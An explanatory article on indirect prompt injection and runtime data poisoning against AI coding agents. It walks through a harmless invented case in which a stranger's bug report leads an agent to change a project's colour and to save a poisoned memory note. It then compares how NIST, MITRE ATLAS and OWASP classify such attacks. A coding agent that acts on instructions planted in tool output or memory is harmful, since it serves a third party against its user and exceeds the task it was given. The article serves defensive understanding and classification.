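# Indirect prompt injection and runtime data poisoning against AI coding agents

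## How a coding agent comes to read an attacker's text

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker puts instructions in something the software will read, such as a web page or a bug report, and the software follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needs no access to the model or the user's computer.

Coding agents are more exposed to this than most programs. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and calls tools in a loop to finish a software task. Widely used ones include Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, OpenAI's Codex, and Copilot cloud agent, from the code-hosting site GitHub. Such agents spend much of their time reading text that people other than the user wrote, and they can act on it. A wider term, runtime data poisoning, covers any false or malicious content that someone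 plants in the material an agent reads while working. The content need not include an instruction: a forged error log that sends an agent after the wrong fault would count. (Standards bodies draw the line between "injection" and "poisoning" in different places.)

### The agent's loop

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. An ordinary program called the harness passes text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as opening a file, and returns the results to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness does this.

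The developer types a request, say for a diagram in the project's README file. The harness adds the request to a longer text, the prompt, and sends it all to the model. The model returns either a final message to the developer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints the README. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model, which chooses its next step from a prompt that now includes the README. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for one request, until the model returns a message instead of a tool call.

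A model's context is all the text it has available when it chooses a step. Text that enters the context tends to stay there. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a paragraph that the agent read at its third step is still there at its thirtieth. The harness compacts the conversation, replacing the full record with a shorter version, only when it nears the model's size limit. Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude Code works* describes the same procedure and warns that compaction can lose detailed instructions from early in a conversation. A long session may therefore lose a warning that the developer gave at the start but keep text that the agent read later.

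The loop also lets the agent choose what to read. In Anthropic's example, a developer asks Claude to fix failing tests. Claude might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The developer did not name any of these files, and nobody approved them in advance.

### What fills the context, and who can write it

| Source | What it typically holds | Who can write to it |
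|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The task and later corrections | The developer, plus the author of anything the developer pastes in |
| System prompt and settings | Standing rules, a description of the sandbox | The vendor, the developer and the developer's employer |
| Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md | Project conventions that the agent loads automatically | Anyone who can get a change into the repository |
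| The rest of the repository | Code, comments, documentation, outside packages | Contributors, and the maintainers of those packages |
| Tool descriptions | The name, purpose and inputs of each tool | Whoever runs the tool |
| Tool outputs | Test results, error logs, bug reports | Anyone who can write to the system behind the tool |
| Web pages | Manuals, forum answers | The site's owner, and often any visitor who can post |
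| Messages | Email, chat, review comments | Anyone who can send one |
| Memory | Notes that the agent saved earlier | The agent, and through it the authors of what it read |

The text in the top two rows comes mostly from people the developer has reason to trust. Further down the table, the number of people who could have written the text grows quickly. An error log, for instance, can contain text from strangers even though it looks like the developer's own data, because programs often log what their users type, and the users of a public website are strangers to the developer.

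Codex labels items in its opening prompt with roles, which have an order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. According to Bolin, a project's instruction files enter under the "user" role, the same role as the programmer's typed request. This is sensible when the programmer wrote the files, but less so when they came with a project the programmer has just downloaded from someone else.

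Memory raises a related problem because the agent writes it. Claude Code saves what it learns about a project, and at the start of each new session it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes, whichever comes first. If something false gets into the notes, the agent starts the next session with it.

Tool descriptions and much of the tool output now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one that looks up tickets in a company's tracker. The server supplies a description of each tool, which the model uses to decide when to call it, and later supplies the tool's output. Bolin notes that a server can also change its list of tools during a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of the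 MCP development kits had recently passed 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year, and Claude's own directory listed over 950 servers. Downloads are a poor count of users because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but use of MCP is clearly growing.

In principle an agent should not give all these sources equal weight. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sets out the usual ranking of whose instructions should prevail: first the developer of the system, then the operator who deploys it, then the user, and last the environment, which takes in everything the tools bring back. Chu argues that most agents in practice treat the environment as highly trustworthy, because tool outputs typically re-enter the context with no explicit mark of how far to trust them. For Codex this needs a small qualification.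 In Bolin's worked example the printed file comes back under a label that identifies it as a tool's output. The label records where the text came from, but it carries no place in the order of priority, and the model still has to work out what the text may ask of it. (Why models are bad at this is a theoretical question in its own right.)

### Permissions and the developer's rights

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in the terminal can run any command the developer could run. This access is broad because an agent that fixes tests has to run them, which means starting the project's build tools and package manager, and an operating system ordinarily gives a program the rights of the person who started it. A stranger who can write only to a public bug tracker may therefore, through the agent, influence a process that can read the developer's files and use the developer's saved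 logins. Claude Code copies each file before editing it so the developer can reverse the edit, but these copies can't undo changes to a remote database or a live website.

Vendors narrow this reach with sandboxes and approval policies, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes. A sandbox limits what a command can technically do, regardless of the model's output, while an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. By default, Codex runs commands on the developer's machine without network access, lets them write only inside the current project, and asks before going further. OpenAI's cloud version removes passwords and other secrets before the agent starts work. Bolin points out that the local sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides, so MCP tools have to enforce their own limits.

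Claude Code has changed how it balances asking for permission against working without interruption. In Manual mode, it asks before most edits, commands and network requests, and Anthropic found that users accept 93% of those prompts. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions start interactive terminal sessions and sessions in the VS Code editor in an "auto" mode, where a second model reviews most actions in place of the developer. The second model blocks actions that go beyond the request or appear to stem from hostile content the agent has read. Anthropic says auto mode does not guarantee safety.

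Anthropic states that the Claude Code program, not the model, enforces permission rules, so instructions in a prompt or a project file can shape what Claude attempts without changing what the program allows. These rules still apply when the model follows an attacker's instructions. But a rule that lets the agent edit project files also allows edits that serve the attacker. Most of the difficulty with coding agents comes from unwanted actions of a kind that the developer has already permitted.

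### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions into a chatbot to override those of the company running it, whereas in indirect prompt injection the attacker is a third party and the user is usually the victim. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), links indirect injection to a capability it calls resource control, meaning that the attacker can modify documents, web pages or other resources that the model reads at run time.

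Direct prompt injection was noticed first. In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI, and a Twitter user wrote of a prompt-injection attack the same month. The name caught on in September, after Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3, told to translate a passage, followed a command inside the passage instead. The next day the programmer Simon Willison proposed calling this prompt injection. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a carelessly written program builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor can type a further command and have it executed. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Willison hoped that language models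 might one day offer the same separation. Four days later, Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" the attack, and in an April 2023 update to the first article he judged the separation extremely difficult and perhaps impossible with current designs.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, most people had assumed that the attacker would be the one typing. They argued that once an application fetches outside material, an attacker can affect other people's sessions remotely by putting instructions where the application is likely to look. They grouped the routes by how the text reaches the application. It can sit on a public page until a search retrieves it, arrive in an unsolicited email, or be pasted in by a user whom the attacker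 has tricked. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on test applications they built around GPT-4, and on code-completion tools, which suggest the next lines as a programmer types. For completion tools, the attacker's text was in code that a developer imports from a public repository.

These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would work. The completion tools of the time only made suggestions, so a person had to act on one before it could cause harm. An agent that runs commands carries out many of the steps without that person.

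### Run time and training time

NIST lists resource control alongside another attacker capability, control of training data. Models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the public internet. In training-data poisoning, an attacker slips material into such a collection to change what a model learns. The attacker can, for example, teach the model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. Every product that uses the altered model then has the same flaw.

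Runtime attacks change what a model reads during a particular task without changing the model itself, which behaves normally when given clean material. The same web page could endanger a future model if a company's crawler collects it for training, or the current task if an agent fetches it while working.

Runtime poisoning and training-data poisoning need different remedies. Once someone deletes a malicious bug report, later sessions will not read it, unless the agent has copied its contents into memory. Chu observes that even then the memory notes are text an auditor can inspect, whereas a flaw in the model's learned parameters leaves no such record. According to NIST, finding poisoned items in a large training dataset may also be very difficult.

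### Five stages of an attack

An indirect injection must pass through five stages: someone places text where an agent may find it, the agent retrieves the text, the model treats it as guidance, the agent acts on it, and the action has an effect outside the conversation. An attack can fail at any stage, and an invented, deliberately harmless example shows how.

Mira maintains an open-source calendar program. In the project's public bug tracker, a stranger correctly reports that the program shows the wrong date on leap days. The stranger also asks whoever fixes the bug to change the program's default colour from blue to green, which Mira has never wanted. Posting this text required only an account on the site.

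Mira tells a coding agent to fix the leap-day bug and points it to the report. The agent calls the bug tracker's tool, which adds the whole report to the agent's context, including the colour request. The attack would have stopped here if Mira had described the bug herself and kept the agent away from the tracker. Products guard this stage differently. GitHub lets only people with write access to a project set Copilot cloud agent to work, and never shows the agent comments from anyone else. This is a real barrier, but Copilot also takes on issues that people assign to it, and any visitor can open an issue on most public projects, so a maintainer with full rights may well give the agent text that a stranger wrote.

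Next the model has to decide whether to treat the colour request as a third party's remark and mention it to Mira, or as part of the job. The choice is hard because bug reports exist to ask for changes, and Mira did tell the agent to deal with this one. But she delegated only the leap-day repair. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, a study of personal assistants, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the general point that permission to publish content does not give someone authority to direct another person's agent.

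If the model treats the request as guidance, the agent edits the file that sets the colour. A permission prompt or a reviewing model could still stop the edit, but there is little cause for objection because Mira asked the agent to edit the project's files. The sandbox wouldn't block the edit either.

The edit affects no one until it leaves Mira's working copy. GitHub requires a person to review and merge what Copilot cloud agent proposes, and a reviewer who reads the proposed changes will probably notice a line about colour in a fix to the calendar's arithmetic. If Mira merges the change without reading it, every user who updates the program gets a green calendar. Two researchers could therefore report very different success rates for the same agent if one counts edits and the other counts merged changes.

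The stages of an attack can be far apart in time. Chu classifies attacks by whether the time between planting and harm falls within a single call to the model, within one session, or across several sessions. Suppose the agent leaves the colour alone but saves a note that the project prefers green. Weeks later Mira asks for a new settings page, and the agent reads its notes and makes the page green. The note and its later use both look ordinary, and a person who reviews only one of the sessions will not see both the bug report and the green page.

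## Whether to call these attacks injection or poisoning

In the case of Mira's green calendar, a stranger wrote a colour request into a bug report, and a coding agent that read the report acted on it. A security team could correctly record this under more than one name. An analyst using NIST's taxonomy would call it an indirect prompt injection, while one using the catalogue of MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, could call it "AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning".

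The standards bodies can label the same attack differently because they classify by different criteria. NIST starts from what the attacker controls. MITRE catalogues the techniques an attacker uses, and one attack usually involves several. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks, groups the problems a developer has to manage.

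### NIST and the attacker's capabilities

NIST pairs each attacker capability with a kind of attack. Control of training data allows data poisoning. Control of the model, meaning the ability to change its parameters directly, allows model poisoning. Query access, which any chatbot user has, allows direct prompt injection. Resource control, meaning control over what the model reads at run time, allows indirect prompt injection.

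The stranger in Mira's case had resource control over only one page of a bug tracker, so NIST's term for the attack is indirect prompt injection. NIST also sorts attacks by their goal. An indirect injection can make a system unavailable, expose private information, or violate the system's integrity by making it produce output that serves the attacker's objective instead of its own. The green calendar is a mild integrity violation.

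So far, "poisoning" has referred to attacks on training and "injection" to attacks at run time, but NIST also lists "knowledge base poisoning" as a technique of indirect prompt injection. The knowledge base is the document collection in a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches the collection for passages related to the user's question and adds the best matches to the model's prompt. An attacker who gets a document into the collection can influence the answers to chosen questions. NIST cites a framework called Phantom, which demonstrated that a single poisoned document could serve several different attacker goals. Because the technique does not affect the model's training, NIST classifies it as injection and uses "poisoning" to describe the tampering with the collection.

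A planted document that is false but contains no instructions fits NIST's scheme less neatly. It counts as indirect prompt injection under NIST's definition, which depends on the attacker's ability to modify outside sources that enter the model's context. But NIST explains indirect injection by the fact that models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so someone who controls the data can slip in instructions. That explanation doesn't fit a document that is merely false, which could mislead even a reader who never took orders from documents. NIST has no separate heading for this kind of attack.

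### MITRE's catalogue uses both words

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems and gives each one a maturity rating, which records how strong the evidence for it is. The ratings come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting. It is "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise, where testers play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic system. It is "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

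The entries that matter most for coding agents, as they stood in the July 2026 version, are these:

| MITRE's entry | What the attacker does | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (T0051.001) | Gets malicious prompts to the model through a separate data channel, such as a database or website | Demonstrated |
| LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered (T0051.002) | Has a user's action or an event in the victim's systems set off the injection | Demonstrated |
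| RAG Poisoning (T0070) | Puts malicious content into data that a RAG system indexes, so that later searches return it | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (T0080.000) | Changes stored memory, so that the effect lasts into future sessions | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread (T0080.001) | Introduces instructions that affect the rest of a conversation | Demonstrated |
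| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093) | Submits malicious prompts to an application open to the public, for an AI system to read later | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (T0099) | Manipulates data in a source that an agent reaches through a tool | Feasible |
| AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Definition and Instructions (T0110.000) | Tampers with the description or instructions that tell the model what a tool does | Demonstrated |
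| AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Implementation (T0110.001) | Tampers with the tool's program code | Realized |
| AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Runtime Response (T0110.002) | Makes a malicious or compromised tool return misleading output on purpose | Feasible |

MITRE's entry for tool data poisoning comes closest to describing what happened to Mira. It lists source-code repositories, databases, search indexes and third-party data services among the sources an attacker might tamper with. The planted content may be false or misleading information, or instructions meant to cause an indirect prompt injection once the agent retrieves them. The shorter wording in MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* also covers both. MITRE's catalogue therefore has a category for false information that contains no instructions, while NIST's taxonomy does not.

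In a revision dated 31 July 2026, MITRE distinguished this entry from related ones. If the agent fetches text directly from a website that the attacker runs, the label may instead be "drive-by compromise", an older term for attacks that reach people through the pages they visit. If a malicious tool alters its own output, the label is tool poisoning. If the attacker submits the text through a public-facing application that the victim controls, prompt infiltration may apply as well. MITRE gives service desks and ticketing systems as examples, and a public bug tracker is similar.

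At least three of MITRE's labels therefore apply to Mira's bug report. The stranger infiltrated a prompt by posting the report, poisoned a data source that the agent's tool reads, and indirectly injected the prompt into the model when the agent retrieved the text. MITRE's labels describe steps in an attack, and an analyst is supposed to list every step the attacker took, so needing several labels is not a fault in the catalogue.

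The ratings are easier to misread than the definitions. MITRE gives both prompt injection as a whole and its direct form the top grade, Realized, but rates the indirect form only Demonstrated. Someone who checks only the parent entry will get the wrong grade for indirect attacks. Tool data poisoning has the lowest grade, Feasible, while prompt infiltration, which may describe the same bug report, is Demonstrated, most likely because each grade reflects only the evidence filed under its own heading. A security team shouldn't take "Feasible" here as reassurance, since researchers have shown closely related attacks on working products.

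### OWASP's two lists

OWASP publishes one list of top risks for applications built on language models and another for agents. It released the 2026 edition of the language-model list in August. Hundreds of experts contributed, and OWASP tested their collective judgement against thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection ranks first, disclosure of sensitive information second, and excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than is safe, third. Supply-chain risks rank fourth, and data and model poisoning fifth.

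Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines prompt injection as input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. This definition doesn't require the input to contain an instruction, so taken literally it would cover a convincing lie.

OWASP's previous edition is more specific about poisoning. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* describes it as the manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of a model's training, and fine-tuning is the narrower stage that follows, so tampering with the data for either fits NIST's idea of poisoning. Embedding data is harder to classify. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a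 passage, and RAG systems commonly use embeddings to find passages that match a question. Someone who plants a document in a searchable collection may therefore be tampering with embedding data without affecting the model's training. OWASP's 2025 wording would let an analyst call this data poisoning, whereas NIST, as noted above, classifies it as injection.

The 2026 edition seems to have moved OWASP somewhat closer to NIST. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the security vendor Invicti, the prompt-injection entry now covers effects that persist in memory, which are a run-time problem, and the poisoning entry now also covers the subversion of fine-tuning, which is a training problem. The list also has a separate entry, in ninth place, for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, so the documents in a RAG collection could still fall under more than one entry.

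CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the first edition of OWASP's newer list, the one for agents, to 9 December 2025 and says the two lists are designed for use together. Cyber Security News reports that in the 2026 document OWASP distinguishes a language model used as a component from one that serves as an actor, and tells teams to apply both lists once a model has tools, lasting memory and permission to execute actions. Coding agents such as Claude Code fit that description.

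Two entries in the agentic list are relevant to Mira's case: goal hijack, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve, and memory and context poisoning. *OWASP GenAI Security*, an unofficial guide from OWASP Hub, puts memory poisoning first when it describes what the agentic list covers. Neither entry has the word "injection" in its name, though an injected instruction is an obvious way to cause either.

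To help people who work with several vocabularies, an appendix to OWASP's 2026 list maps each of the ten risks to other schemes, including ATLAS. In connection with this mapping, Cyber Security News mentions NIST's risk-management framework and generative AI profile, but not the taxonomy in which NIST separates injection from poisoning. Teams may therefore have to translate between OWASP's and NIST's uses of these terms by hand.

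### Where "runtime data poisoning" fits

"Runtime data poisoning" is a descriptive phrase, not a category in NIST's taxonomy or MITRE's catalogue or one of OWASP's ten headings for language-model applications. The nearest official entry is MITRE's AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, because it concerns the sources an agent consults while working and covers false content as well as instructions. RAG poisoning, context poisoning and the runtime-response form of tool poisoning cover related cases. Under NIST's taxonomy, nearly all runtime data poisoning would be indirect prompt injection.

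The phrase "runtime data poisoning" is still useful because it covers both a forged error log and a bug report containing an unwanted request, and an agent's owner has to worry about both. But readers who learned NIST's terms or the older machine learning research will take "data poisoning" to mean poisoning of training data. If a writer drops "runtime" even once, these readers may inspect the model's training data, which the attack didn't touch.

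### Planting and effect

Both terms can apply to the same attack if poisoning means planting the content and injection means its effect on the model. On this reading, the stranger poisoned Mira's tracker by posting the report, and the injection happened later, when the model took the colour request as part of its job.

Much of MITRE's wording supports this reading. Its entry on tool data poisoning describes planted instructions as intended to cause an indirect prompt injection when the agent retrieves them, so the poisoning comes before the injection. The order is the same in RAG poisoning, where the attacker contaminates an index and affects a later conversation. NIST also uses "knowledge base poisoning" for the state of a document collection, and classifies the attack as a whole as injection. This reading is also useful when an attack fails. If the agent reads Mira's report and ignores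 the colour request, the tracker still contains planted text, so an analyst can record a poisoned source and a failed injection.

When an agent has memory, poisoning doesn't always happen before injection. MITRE notes that an attacker can insert false memories through a direct or indirect prompt injection, in which case the injection comes first and the poisoned memory is its result. This happened to Mira's agent in the version of the story where it left the colour alone but saved a note that the project prefers green. The stranger planted text in the tracker, the text influenced the model to save the note in its own memory, and weeks later the note influenced the model again. Planting and effect are still distinct events here, but they alternate.

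Tool poisoning is a worse fit for the term "injection", because when an attacker changes a tool's program code, the harm may not depend on the model at all. In MITRE's example, a poisoned email tool sends the message the user wanted and also copies it to the attacker. The attack involves no injection, since the model makes an ordinary request to send an email and sees no sign of the copy.

The standards bodies do not keep to the distinction either. MITRE's definition of RAG poisoning begins with adversaries who "inject malicious content" into indexed data, which is poisoning under this reading. The term "prompt infiltration" also refers to planting but contains neither word. The reading works as a rule of thumb for documents, web pages and bug reports, but none of NIST, MITRE or OWASP has adopted it, and an analyst who relies on it in a written report should say so.

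### Three questions for sorting a case

Before consulting any of the catalogues, a person can mostly settle how to classify an incident by asking three questions about what happened.

The label depends on whether the attack works in training or at run time. If someone tampered with material that a model learned from, all three bodies call it data poisoning. If the model is unchanged and the attack came through something it read at run time, NIST calls it indirect prompt injection, and the other two bodies offer a choice of labels. Investigators can also use this distinction to decide whether to examine the model's training data or the sources the agent read.

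The choice of term depends partly on whether the planted text carries instructions or only false facts. Text that carries instructions falls under the prompt-injection entries of every scheme. If it has only false facts, it fits MITRE's data-poisoning entries well and the injection entries badly. Instructions and facts can be hard to tell apart, though. A bug report that describes how a program is supposed to look is worded as a statement, but a developer would normally treat it as a request, and an agent might too.

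*Does it persist?* Text can persist in several places. A malicious report stays in the tracker until someone deletes it, and can affect any number of agents in the meantime. Text can also persist in the agent's current conversation, which MITRE calls thread poisoning, or in stored memory that later sessions load. A "yes" answer should include where the text persists, because deleting one copy doesn't remove the others.

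Under MITRE's definitions, a good share of successful indirect injections against a coding agent would also count as thread poisoning. Tool output normally stays in the context, so an injection that affects one step can easily keep affecting the next thirty. Adding the second label therefore gives the analyst little new information.

The table applies the three schemes to Mira's bug report.

| Scheme | Label | Does it apply to the bug report? |
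|---|---|---|
| NIST | Data poisoning | No. The stranger changed nothing that the model learned from |
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection | Yes. The stranger controlled text that the model read at run time |
| MITRE | Prompt infiltration | Yes. The stranger posted the request in a public tracker |
| MITRE | Tool data poisoning | Yes. The agent reads the tracker through a tool |
| MITRE | Indirect prompt injection | Yes. The request reached the model through the report, not from Mira |
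| MITRE | Triggered prompt injection | Only if a new report sets the agent to work automatically |
| MITRE | Thread poisoning | Only if the request goes on influencing later steps |
| MITRE | Memory poisoning | Only if the agent saves the preference for green |
| MITRE | Tool poisoning | No. The tracker's tool passed on faithfully what the stranger wrote |
| OWASP, language-model list | Prompt injection | Yes. Outside text changed the agent's behaviour in an unintended way |
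| OWASP, language-model list | Data and model poisoning | Not unless the report also enters training or embedding data |
| OWASP, agentic list | Goal hijack | Yes. The agent took up an aim that Mira did not give it |
| OWASP, agentic list | Memory and context poisoning | Most clearly if the agent saves the preference for green |

The "yes" for goal hijack is debatable, because the agent still fixed the leap-day fault. The stranger added to the agent's goals rather than replacing them. NIST's description covers both cases, since it describes a hijacked agent as one that performs the attacker's task instead of, or in addition to, the user's.

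### Cases that fit badly

*False facts without instructions.* Suppose the stranger's report contains no instructions, only the false claim that 2100 is a leap year. An agent that believed this would change the calendar and introduce a fault. A good model would probably know the rule about century years, but it would have more trouble spotting a forged error log, because it has no other way to check the events described. Under MITRE's definitions, this is tool data poisoning and not indirect prompt injection, because the report contains no malicious prompt. Under NIST's, the attacker's resource control still points to indirect prompt injection. Under the broad definition in Infosecurity Magazine, the report is a prompt injection if it alters the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend.

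MITRE's treatment seems better, because a single label for instructions and falsehoods would hide the fact that a defence against one may do nothing about the other. A model has to recognise that an instruction's author had no authority to give it, but to resist a falsehood it has to find out that the claim is false, and the author's authority may not matter. Mira, for example, would not have minded the agent believing a stranger about leap days if the stranger was right.

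NIST's 2025 taxonomy mentions memory as a feature of some agents but has no separate category for poisoned memory. An analyst could argue that saved notes are a resource the model reads at run time, but the attacker here had no access to the notes and could only influence the agent that wrote them. MITRE has a specific entry for poisoned memory. OWASP's agentic list puts it under memory and context poisoning, while its language-model list now puts persistence in memory under prompt injection, if Invicti's summary is right. Two teams that both follow OWASP could therefore classify the same poisoned note differently.

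The choice between "injection" and "poisoning" matters less if the analyst records the note and the injection separately. They date from different times, perhaps weeks apart, and need separate fixes.

MITRE counts tampering with a tool's description as tool poisoning, and explains that a poisoned description can affect an agent that never calls the tool, because the descriptions of all connected tools may be in the context together. The poisoned description works by giving the model instructions, so it is also a prompt injection in the ordinary sense, and MITRE acknowledges that tool poisoning often leads to prompt injection. Two of NIST's categories could apply. The model reads the description as a resource at run time, which suggests indirect prompt injection, but NIST also counts third-party plugins among the supply-chain risks of AI systems. OWASP's list for language models presents the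 same choice, between its first and fourth entries.

The hardest distinction in this area concerns text that a tool returns. If the operator of the tracker's MCP server added the colour request to a genuine report on its way to the agent, MITRE would call this tool poisoning, in the runtime-response form. If the stranger writes the same sentence in the tracker and the server passes it on unchanged, MITRE calls it tool data poisoning. The model receives the same words in both cases, so a transcript of the agent's session would look the same. MITRE's distinction is sound, but an investigator can apply it only by checking the tracker's own records to see whether the request was ever there.

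### What the label changes in practice

The label affects who is expected to fix the problem. If an incident is classed as training-data poisoning, that is whoever made the model or supplied the dataset. NIST's advice for them includes publishing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change when anyone alters a file, so that people who download training data can check it. Such a check would not have helped Mira. For indirect prompt injection, NIST assigns part of the work to model makers, who can train models to rank instructions by how much to trust their source. The rest falls to application designers, who can divide work among several models with different permissions or let a model reach untrusted data only through well-defined interfaces. For a poisoned tool, the publisher has to act first, but every user also has to remove their own copy, because MITRE warns that installed copies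 may keep misbehaving after the malicious package has disappeared from public listings.

Using a single label can also lead a team to stop before it has fixed the whole problem. If the team treats Mira's incident only as a poisoned tracker, it may delete the report but leave the note about green in the agent's memory, and the agent will be just as likely to follow the next stranger's instructions. A team that sees only an injection may complain to the model's vendor and leave the report in place for other people's agents to read.

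The label also affects the choice of control. One of the measures NIST suggests against indirect injection is filtering instructions out of third-party material. That could catch a colour request, but a false claim about the year 2100 contains no instruction to filter out. OWASP draws a similar distinction in its guidance on AI security controls. Its *Development-time threats* covers the poisoning of planning systems, meaning the libraries and templates from which an agent makes its plans. It recommends protecting them against tampering and checking each generated plan against policy before execution. For stores of plans that the agent uses at run time, it refers readers to an additional control, augmentation data integrity, which protects the material that a system adds to a model's prompt.

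The MITRE label that best fits Mira's problem, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, has no countermeasures listed yet in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences. D3FEND connects attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects that both involve, such as files or network traffic. Its page for this attack lists no such objects so far and invites contributions.

In OWASP's announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded its language-model list, advises security teams to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable limits on what it can access, decide and do. This approach depends less on naming the attack correctly, because the limits work the same way whether an instruction or a false statement fooled the AI. Someone still has to diagnose the attack afterwards to find and remove the planted text.

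The choice of label matters most for statistics. OWASP ranks prompt injection first, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that recorded incidents are relatively few. The incident data have other problems, but part of the gap may come from how people file cases. If an injected agent leaks a customer's records, the victim may report a disclosure of sensitive information without ever learning what the agent had read. If the agent deletes a database, the victim may file the case under excessive agency. Injection caused both incidents, but a count that allows one label per incident would miss it.

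MITRE's scheme can cause the opposite error, because Mira's single bug report produces three entries or more. Adding up the entries from a year of incidents would give a total well above the number of attacks. Comparing two organisations' figures is therefore unsafe until it is clear what each counted. One may have counted every planted text it found, and the other only the cases in which an agent obeyed.

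## Theoretical arguments about separating instructions from data

Mira's calendar turned green because a model treated a stranger's sentence as an instruction. Conventional software can avoid this mistake by keeping commands separate from data, but language models have no such separation. Some researchers want to build one into the model, while others prefer to design the surrounding software so that the mistake does little harm.

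### One sequence of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first layer converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and later layers combine these lists to predict the next token. The system prompt, Mira's request and the stranger's bug report go through this process as one sequence.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) illustrates the problem with a bug-fixing agent. The developer prompts the model to inspect a bug report and fix the relevant issues. The software appends the report to the prompt and sends the model the combined string. The report's author can include instructions too, and they reach the model in the same form as the developer's.

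The word "change" has the same embedding whether the user or a stranger typed it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, compared a collection of system prompts with ordinary user messages. Depending on the model's vocabulary, 62% to 82% of the tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the messages. A model therefore has to infer from context which words are instructions it should follow.

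Role markers, such as the labels that Codex puts on its prompt, supply some of that context. In training, models learn to give text marked as the developer's more weight than text marked as a tool's output. But this is only a learned convention, and text under any marker can still affect the next action. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary. Attackers can sometimes forge the markers, since these often come from the same vocabulary as the rest of the text. Software can strip out forgeries to keep the labels accurate, but the model may still follow instructions in text correctly labeled as tool output.

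### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Language models receive instructions and data through a single channel, which NIST compares to the flaw behind SQL injection. Programmers fixed that flaw with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input, so the database treats the input as a value even if it reads like a command.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equally complete fix. Parameterised queries work because a database inherently handles instructions and data differently, but inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking the data for it, tries to add the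 distinction to a technology that doesn't have one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

NIST and David C don't really contradict each other, since NIST compares the two flaws and David C compares the remedies. Even if someone invented a parameterised query for language models, one difference between the flaws would remain. A database never needs to treat a customer's surname as a command, but a coding agent often needs to follow instructions in a bug report, such as steps to reproduce the fault. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, makes the same point about agents in general, noting that users give them incomplete instructions and expect them to pick up more along the way. Perfectly separating instructions from data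 would therefore still leave someone to decide which instructions from outside sources an agent may follow.

### The confused deputy and the dangerous combination

David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy. A deputy is a program that has its own authority and acts on requests from others. An attacker who lacks that authority tricks the program into using it for them. Mira's agent fits this description well. The stranger can't edit her project, but the agent can, and it made an edit because the stranger asked.

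Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. David C considers language models "inherently confusable" because they can't make that check reliably. He therefore advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be a poor choice for the system.

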